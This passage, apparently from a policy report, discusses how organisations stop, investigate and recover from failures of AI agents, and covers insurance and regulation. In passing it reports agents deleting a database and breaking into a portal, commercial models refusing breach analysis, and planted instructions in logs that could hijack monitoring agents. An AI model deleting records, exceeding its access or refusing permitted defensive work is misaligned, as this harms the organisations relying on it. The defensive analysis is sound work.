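| The issuer cancels the token | Tokens derived from it still work, and systems that stored an earlier permission check still accept the agent |

Zhu and Wang propose withdrawing the original grant of authority and then placing a "fence" at every system that could carry out an action under it. The fence rejects any action that depends on the old grant, no matter how long ago the agent requested it. The systems then account for every message still in transit. The result can be "quiescent", "not quiescent" or "indeterminate", and a lack of replies never counts as success.

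In small simulations without real outside services, a scheduled action still went through after cancellation alone, and after withdrawing the agent's access grant without blocking its old requests (fencing). Withdrawing the grant and fencing together stopped the action. If a supplier offers no way to block or check old requests, the operator cannot confirm that the agent has stopped.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a legal and technical "kill switch" in which cancelling a credential also cancels every credential derived from it, so that no one has to find each sub-agent. But this can also stop legitimate work. If the sales and finance departments have each authorised the same reporting agent and sales withdraws, the agent should keep working for finance. *VERA* (2026) describes a way to withdraw one such authorisation without disturbing the other. It also warns that if both departments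 withdraw at once, a program that works out the effect of each withdrawal separately would wrongly leave the agent running, because neither withdrawal alone is enough to stop it.

In a fast-moving failure, the retailer should probably cancel everything first and restore the legitimate agents afterwards, because restarting idle agents is easier than correcting wrong payments. A hospital may not be able to cancel everything. The Five Eyes agencies recommend designing agents to keep some functions when others fail. With that design, the hospital's agent could still display appointments after losing permission to change them.

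Staff should also avoid deleting the agent in a hurry, because investigators need its records. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) separates suspending an agent from retiring it, which keeps those records.

### Holding actions until it is too late to regret them

A hold before an action takes effect, like Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions, helps only if it gives staff time to notice a problem and for their cancellation to take effect. In an example from *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), an agent submits a $50,000 trade on a blockchain, a shared ledger that adds transactions in batches called blocks. The trade has to wait 64 blocks, and cancelling the agent's authority takes about 20 blocks to become final. If the owner cancels after 5 blocks, the cancellation is final at block 25 and the trade fails. If she cancels at block 50, the cancellation is not final until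 about block 70, after the wait has ended, so the trade may go through.

The hold has to last longer than it takes to notice the fault and revoke access. For the retailer that is 20 minutes, so a 30-minute hold on refunds would have saved all 400. Customers would hardly notice the delay. A hold is less useful for a trading firm, which might lose money on every delayed order. It is also less useful when a fault takes weeks to discover.

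Hardware could also react faster than people. NVIDIA says that its Sentry design can isolate an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its boundary, according to *Law at the Speed of AI*. The refund agent would not have triggered it, because that agent is supposed to pay refunds.

### Finding what the agent changed

After the agent stops, staff need to know what it did from a record it could not have altered. The Five Eyes agencies recommend running agents in environments without write access to logs. The payment system, for instance, can record each refund itself. A useful entry contains the old and new values and, as in the benefits agency example, the information the agent acted on.

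The logs may be very large. Hugging Face says its AI agents went through the records of the intrusion in hours instead of the days this usually takes. In ISACA's poll, only 43 per cent of respondents were highly confident that their organisations could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leaders or regulators.

*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* warns that finding no bulk copying in the reviewed logs does not prove that no data left the system. An organisation that can't establish what an intruder reached has to replace every credential the intruder could have reached. This is harder if services share credentials, because staff must update all those services together. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that one shared credential in the Hugging Face intrusion carried full administrator rights.

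### Restoring records and money

A backup helps only if the agent can't delete it, so it should be in a separate account, under credentials that no agent holds. Staff should practise restoring from it, and should keep old copies long enough to have one from before the agent started causing damage. If a firm overwrites its backups after 14 days and an agent has been corrupting records for 20, every remaining copy contains errors.

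Restoring the retailer's whole database would erase every genuine order since the update. It would also leave the refunds in customers' bank accounts, because the retailer's backup doesn't include the bank's records. A compensating transaction works better. It leaves the wrong entry in place and adds another to offset it, such as a new charge to the customer's card. Each correction needs a unique number, so that running the repair twice doesn't charge anyone twice. Some corrections will fail because customers have closed their accounts or dispute the charge. If 90 per cent succeed, the retailer loses £2,000 instead of £20,000, but it will also have annoyed many customers.

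Replacing servers that an attacker has taken over is often safer than repairing them. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, attributes the response to replacing credentials in bulk, using servers designed to be replaced rather than altered, and analysing the logs with AI.

The agent also needs to be restored, and the Five Eyes agencies recommend keeping earlier versions so that operators can return to one that behaved well. Restoring an earlier version corrects what the agent does next, but not the records it has already changed. The retailer might restart the agent on the old model with a limit of one refund a minute, check a sample of refunds by hand and then raise the limit. It should also release the backlog gradually, because thousands of requests arriving at once could overload the payment system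 or trip the circuit breaker again.

### Working without the agent

While the agent is off, people have to do some of its work, and a backlog builds if too few remain, as at the benefits agency. The retailer could prioritise large refunds and customers who have waited a week, but only if its clerks can see the requests without the agent.

The clerks also have to remember how to do the job, and they need current instructions, access to the underlying systems and a list of phone numbers that doesn't depend on the company network. Staff who have spent two years only supervising the agent may know its screens better than the refund rules. An organisation could switch the agent off for one afternoon a month and have people do its work. This would keep their skills fresh and show how many cases they can handle and which other systems stop when the agent does. How often staff need this practice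 probably depends on how complicated the work is.

### When many organisations recover together

Suppose specialist security firms can investigate 50 cases at a time and each takes three days. If 1,000 organisations fail on the same morning, the last 50 wait 57 days for help. Without an agreed order of priority, help will go to whoever has a contract or pays most, and a small water company may wait behind a chain of clothes shops. Sharing results would shorten the queue, because if the same fault caused the failures, the first team to understand it can publish instructions that let many other organisations recover on their own.

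The common supplier also faces a rush, as its customers all call and their systems all try to reconnect at once. Suppose that 10,000 agents request new tokens from a service that can issue 100 a second. It could serve them all in 100 seconds if each waited its turn. But if agents give up after ten seconds and ask again, their old requests stay in the queue, and the service spends its time issuing tokens that no agent will collect. The reconnecting servers in the 2025 AWS outage had a similar problem. If the supplier instead admits 500 agents every ten seconds, all 10,000 are reconnected in 200 seconds.

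Services also have to restart in the right order. Login systems and databases come first, then monitoring, then agents that can only read data, and finally agents that can make payments or change records. Recovery can stall when services depend on each other. For example, engineers are locked out if they must log in through the identity service to repair it. Organisations can prepare for this by keeping a strictly guarded emergency account that works without that service.

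When a failure affects several organisations, nobody may be able to decide the order in which they restart their agents. A hospital's ordering agent, for example, depends on its supplier's agent, which depends on the bank's. If each organisation waits for proof that its partners are safe, no organisation will restart, but one that restarts too soon may receive the same false data or planted instructions again from a partner's agent. The first organisations to restart could accept only messages that a person has checked, and add automatic connections as each partner confirms that it has recovered. This is slow and requires staff who can do the work by hand.

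### When defenders rely on the same AI

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) said in a 24 July notice about the Hugging Face breach that AI agents could become "a powerful force multiplier for cyber defenders". It advised organisations to start with low-risk uses, monitor what agents do, keep the ability to interrupt or halt them, and make sure people can reverse the agents' actions where necessary.

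The breach supports the claim about defenders, since Hugging Face's own AI helped to detect it and OpenAI says Hugging Face's staff and agents stopped it. Fortune identifies the commercial models that refused much of the later analysis as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face ran a free model instead, which also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials inside the company. It advises others to test such a model before they need it.

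The Australian notice does not discuss what happens if the defenders' agents run on the model that has failed. A supplier could withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, and the company's monitoring would stop along with its other agents. A monitor might also make the same mistake as the faulty agent and miss the problem. If a planted instruction caused the failure, the logs probably contain a copy of it, which could hijack an agent that reads them. This risk applies to free models too.

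Buying a second monitor from another company may not help much, because different models often make the same mistakes. Nagaraj and Lee derive such a limit in their model of monitoring, where adding monitors beyond a certain point no longer improves detection. OpenAI's technical report on the breach concludes that controls for prevention, detection and mitigation should be independent of one another. A simple rule without AI that compares the number of refunds with the number of returned parcels would have caught the retailer's fault. An AI analyst can investigate further, as long as it cannot change anything and people can carry on if it stops.

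### Measured recoveries and permanent harm

Few measured recovery times involving agents are public, and these come from real incidents rather than exercises. PocketOS noticed within ten minutes that its database had been deleted, but took about three days to recover the data. OpenAI began revoking affected credentials on 19 July, six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face ended (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). In the Drift breach, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the stolen tokens twelve days after their first known use, and Drift was offline for part of September. These cases differ too much to give a typical recovery time, and in each of them other organisations were available to help.

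Several firms that use the same supplier could collect some of the missing data in an exercise. They would withdraw the supplier's agents for a day, with warning, and record how long each firm took to stop every queued job, switch to manual work and reconnect the agents. The Bank of England's simulations of trading agents instead test whether the agents would act alike.

Even a fast recovery leaves some harm in place. A company can make a stolen password useless by changing it, but it can't change a patient's medical history after somebody has copied it. It can ask recipients to delete a leaked file but can't verify that they did. Similarly, if an agent has released untreated water or sent the wrong medicine to a ward, correcting the instruction protects only people the water or medicine hasn't reached yet.

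## Incentives, insurance and regulation

The organisation that could prevent a large failure is often not the one that would lose most from it. Suppose a control on a company's AI agents costs £3,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a serious incident from 10 to 5 per cent. An incident would cost the company £10,000 and other organisations £90,000. The control would save the company £500 a year on average (5 per cent of £10,000), leaving it £2,500 worse off, so even a well-run company with accurate figures would decline to buy it. But the control would save everyone together £5,000 a year (5 per cent of £100,000), leaving society £2,000 better off.

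The company can have a financial reason to adopt the control even if it bears only part of the cost of an incident. The control pays for itself once the company's share reaches 60, because 5 per cent of 60 is 3, the price of the control.

### Harm that spreads through a network

Nagaraj and Lee prove a similar result for firms whose compromises can spread to one another. In their model, each firm chooses how much of a dangerous ability to remove from its agents, and each further step costs more than the last. A firm counts its own losses, including those from a compromise that spreads to other firms and comes back, but ignores the losses it causes them. It therefore spends too little on removal, and the shortfall is proportional to its reach through every path in the network.

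Suppose a supplier's agents connect to four customers, and each link passes on a quarter of the supplier's risk. The supplier considers only the risk to itself, but the group bears twice that much, because the four customers together bear as much as the supplier. If the supplier would choose to remove 30 per cent of the dangerous ability, the best level for the group is 60 per cent. The customers pass nothing on, so they already choose the right amount. If each customer passed a quarter of the risk it received to each of two more firms, the group would do best if the supplier removed 75 per cent.

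Nagaraj and Lee conclude that a regulator should base each firm's requirements on its position in the network rather than on its risk in isolation. In the example, a rule making the supplier and its four customers all remove 60 per cent would waste four times as much at the customers as it gained at the supplier, leaving the group worse off than with no rule. To set the right requirement for each firm, a regulator would need a map of who can infect whom, and none is known to have one for AI agents.

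Nagaraj and Lee also argue that meetings and pledges can't solve the problem, because each firm's best choice is the same whatever the others do. In an earlier theory by Kunreuther and Heal (2003), a firm gains less from protecting itself if its neighbours are careless, so firms can get stuck at a low level of protection and an agreement might move them all to a higher one. Firms can't get stuck like this in Nagaraj and Lee's model because it adds up the risks from different sources. The older theory seems the better guide when a supplier will probably infect a firm anyway, because the firm then gains little from protecting itself.

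### Liability and contracts

If victims could recover all their losses, the control would save the company in the first example 5 a year, so the company would buy it. But victims would probably recover less. Reed and colleagues explain that a business isn't automatically liable for harm done by a human agent or a machine acting for it. Liability depends on whether the harm was foreseeable and what precautions the business took. An AI agent's mistakes are hard to foresee because the user sets the goal but the agent chooses the means. If courts awarded full damages after half of all incidents, the company would expect each incident to cost it 55, and the control would save it 2.75 a year, slightly less than the control costs. A company with only 40 in assets can't lose more than 40, so the control would save it at most 2 a year.

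It can also be hard to decide whom to sue. Knowledge of the risks is split between a model's developer, which knows its weaknesses, and the customers, who know how they will use it. Some risks appear only when several companies' products work together. Reed and colleagues would keep the customer primarily responsible, but give each company in the chain a share that reflects its contribution, knowledge and ability to prevent the harm. Microsoft funded the research, although the proposal would add to the duties of companies like Microsoft. However, disputes over the shares could last for years, and a company that expects to argue its share down has less reason to buy the control.

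Contracts could help where the victims are customers. If nine customers would each lose 10 in an incident, the control saves them a total of 4.5 a year, which is more than the company's shortfall of 2.5. But each customer would rather let the other eight pay. A big bank might insist on the control even if no other customer did, whereas a small firm usually has to accept the supplier's standard terms, which often cap the supplier's liability at about a year's fees. The Australian agency behind the Medicare statistics portal could not have negotiated protection from the agent that broke in, because it was not a customer for that agent's work.

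### Why insurers dislike losses that arrive together

Insurers can give companies a reason to buy controls by charging lower premiums to those that have them. This works only if the insurer can check the controls. The discount reflects harm to others only if the company is liable for that harm. Nagaraj and Lee leave insurance pricing out of their model.

Suppose an insurer covers the 1,000 organisations in the earlier example, each with a 1 per cent yearly chance of failure, and each failure costs £1 million. Expected claims are £10 million a year whether or not the failures coincide. If the failures are independent, £20 million will cover the claims in almost every year, but a shared fault that stops all 1,000 organisations would cost the insurer £1 billion.

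Investors have to provide the money to cover claims above the expected amount, and they want a return on it. If that return is 8 per cent a year, and ignoring other costs, the premium is about £10,800 per organisation when losses are independent and £89,200 when they occur together. Few organisations would pay the higher price to insure against an expected loss of £10,000. The insurer could instead limit its total payout for any one event to £100 million, but then each organisation would recover only a tenth of its loss after a joint failure.

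Insurers manage storm and flood risk by covering many regions, since a flood in Leeds is unrelated to a storm in Osaka. This approach gives less protection against a faulty AI model update, which could reach customers in both cities at the same time.

Some insurers have responded by excluding AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI-related liabilities. Verisk, which drafts standard wordings for American insurers, prepared generative AI exclusions that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. Other insurers, at Lloyd's, began in 2025 to sell cover developed by the start-up Armilla for losses caused by underperforming AI tools. This cover can suit a firm whose chatbot gives bad advice, but the insurer would still face many claims at once if thousands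 of chatbots failed together. Parametrix expected insurance to cover at most a fifth of the largest US companies' direct losses from the CrowdStrike outage.

If an insurer excludes losses involving AI agents, the insured firm must bear them itself, which may encourage it to be careful. But victims can be left with nothing if the firm goes bankrupt. Governments could take on the largest losses, as Britain and the United States do for terrorism insurance. This would make cover cheaper, but a supplier of AI agents would have even less reason to prevent a disaster unless its premium depended on its controls.

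### What public measures reach

A rule can apply to an AI model, a company that supplies technology, an organisation that uses it, or the connections between organisations. Most existing measures cover only one or two of these.

| Measure | Mainly covers | Connections among organisations |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Financial firms and the technology suppliers they depend on most | Partly, because firms must keep registers of their technology contracts |
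| UK critical third parties regime | Particular services that designated suppliers sell to financial firms | Partly, through shared suppliers |
| EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models | Models and their developers | Only through information passed to companies that build on a model |
| White House accord, September 2026 | The companies that signed it | No |

DORA and the UK regime come closest to dealing with common-cause failures. By July 2026 the European authorities had designated 19 critical suppliers, according to National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System* (2026). The list the authorities published in November 2025 included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

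Britain designated its first four critical third parties, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, with effect from 13 July 2026. The Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg and three other suppliers in November (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). None of the nine is a specialist AI developer. Some sell access to AI models, but supervision covers only specific services that the financial system depends on, so it doesn't automatically extend to those models.

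Designated suppliers must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents, according to Verdict's *UK to regulate major cloud firms to boost financial system resilience* (2026). Regulators can demand information from these suppliers and make rules for them. These powers are better suited to a cloud data centre failure than to an agent that keeps running but pays the wrong people, because the agent's mistake may stem from permissions that the bank chose. The Bank of England's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties* (2026) makes clear that the bank remains responsible for its own suppliers and contingency plans.

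It may start to matter that no AI developer has been designated. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates firms' conduct. The 53 per cent includes many kinds of AI, and doesn't show how many firms use the same model or let it take actions. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), the Bank's deputy governor confirms that the Treasury could designate an AI supplier whose failure would threaten financial stability. The Treasury would not need a new law to do this.

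The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and to give companies that build on them information about what the models can and can't do. Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. These duties could correct some of the ignorance that Reed and colleagues describe, but they don't cover decisions such as whether a company's purchasing agent should have a £50,000 payment limit.

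The White House accord covers internal controls and outside auditors at six AI and chip companies, but it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. If Nagaraj and Lee are right about incentives, companies that sign such a pledge will mostly take the precautions they already wanted for themselves. The accord could do more if customers refused to buy from a company that broke it.

None of the measures in the table directly regulates messages between different firms' agents. Schneier on Security suggests that governments could require, or at least encourage, developers to test how different models interact and publish the results. It also proposes a common identity system for agents. These proposals would address cascades more directly than more tests of individual models.

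### Stress tests and exercises

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA of taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. The committee found that 75 per cent of UK financial firms used AI (Sagar, 2026, *Regulators and govt are 'not doing enough' to manage AI risks*). It recommended AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for AI-driven market shocks.

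Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026) shows that the committee set its end-of-2026 deadline for two other recommendations: FCA guidance on consumer protection and senior managers' responsibilities, and the designation of the major AI and cloud suppliers as critical third parties. The Treasury has designated large cloud companies but no specialist AI developer. Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026) reports that the committee welcomed the July designations but noted that the government might later need to add specific AI firms.

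Replying on 1 April, Breeden agreed that stress tests are useful but did not promise a separate one for AI. The Bank is examining scenarios for how AI investment and adoption could affect the economy and markets, and is adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests. An industry group that includes the authorities has also published two scenarios for firms to practise with, in which attackers use new AI. The simulations of trading agents described earlier are separate.

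On 8 October, financial firms and the authorities practised their response to a worldwide disruption of cloud services, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026). The published description doesn't mention AI, but the exercise tested whether firms can cope with losing a shared supplier, and losing a shared AI model would raise many of the same problems.

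Outages are easier to rehearse than wrong actions by AI agents, because everyone knows when an outage starts. To rehearse wrong actions, testers could change a few hundred records in copies of several banks' systems, without telling the banks' staff which ones, and measure how long each bank took to find and correct them. The test could also show whether one bank's discovery reached other banks with the same supplier in time to help them.

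### Reporting incidents

Prompt reporting could let other organisations cancel a stolen token or switch off a faulty tool before it harms them. The deadlines vary widely.

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | Financial firms with a major technology incident | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and at most 24 hours after learning of it, with fuller reports later |
| UK data protection law | Organisations whose breach of personal data puts people at risk | 72 hours after learning of it |
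| Code of practice under the EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable models that sign the voluntary code | From 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harm |
| California's frontier AI law, SB 53 | Developers of the most capable models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

A reporting deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident doesn't make the company look for incidents. The intrusion into the Medicare statistics portal, for example, went unnoticed for weeks. It also did so little damage that most of these rules would probably not have required a report even if they had applied in Australia.

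These reports also go mainly to regulators, but the people who need the warning may work for a customer of a different supplier. A regulator that receives three reports about the same connector can warn the connector's other users only if the reports include its name and version. But if every report went to everyone, attackers could learn about a weakness before users had fixed it.

Reporting incidents across borders is harder still. The US government announced in September 2026 that it and China would open a channel for AI incidents. That may help the two governments avoid misreading a dangerous event, but it doesn't give a hospital in a third country anyone to contact. Britain wants the G20 group of large economies to agree on common AI safety standards at its summit in Manchester in November 2027. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which relays reporting by Politico, says that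 few people know what form the agreement would take and that the US government resists international regulation. Governments might agree more easily on a shared format for incident reports than on shared rules for AI.

### Are new rules needed?

British regulators argue that they already have most of the powers they need. Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) summarises the Treasury's position that existing rules require firms to manage technology risks, including those from AI. The Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA all reject the criticism that they are waiting to see, according to Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026). Rules that don't name a technology also have the advantage of still applying when the technology changes every few months. For example, a bank that must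 control its payments has to do so whether a clerk, a script or an agent makes them.

This is a good answer for harm inside the bank but a weaker one for harm the bank causes elsewhere, because a firm can meet its own obligations and still spend too little from society's point of view. Reed and colleagues add that regulation usually assumes a firm knows the risks of what it does and can control them, while much of the knowledge about AI lies with its suppliers. They also expect supervision after the event to become ineffective for autonomous AI. In finance, the authorities can already reach those suppliers through the critical third parties regime, so the argument is mostly about whether to use it. Most other industries have no equivalent.

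New rules could also make concentration worse. If compliance costs £2 million a year, that is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a supplier that earns £1 billion and 20 per cent for one that earns £10 million. The small supplier may close or sell itself to the large one, leaving more customers dependent on the same supplier. Customers may also treat official supervision as a mark of quality and move to the supervised companies. The UK regime avoids the direct cost to small suppliers by designating only a few suppliers, but customers could still move to those few. Regulators could offset this by requiring designated suppliers to help customers switch to another supplier before or during a failure.

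The strongest objection is that the evidence is thin. No known failure of AI agents has stopped services across several sectors, and Nagaraj and Lee's numbers are invented. A regulator that banned agents from payments today would give up real savings to prevent a harm whose size nobody has measured.

Limited evidence is a much stronger argument against strict rules, such as bans, than against rules that require incident reports and registers of shared suppliers. Reports and registers cost far less than a ban, and regulators could use the information to judge whether stricter rules were worthwhile. Waiting for evidence from a disaster is also a poor plan, because some of the harm would be irreversible.

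The dispute is also partly about whether organisations use the controls they already have. The Singapore Consensus, a report on AI safety research coordinated by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), concludes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. Its more than 100 contributors, from 13 countries, include staff of several leading AI developers, who have no obvious reason to invite more accountability. The PocketOS incident fits the report's conclusion, since a token with narrower permissions and a delay before deletion were both familiar precautions. But PocketOS and its customers bore most of the loss, and Railway added the delay without any new law. The case for legal requirements is stronger where the victims have no contract with the company that could have prevented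 the harm.
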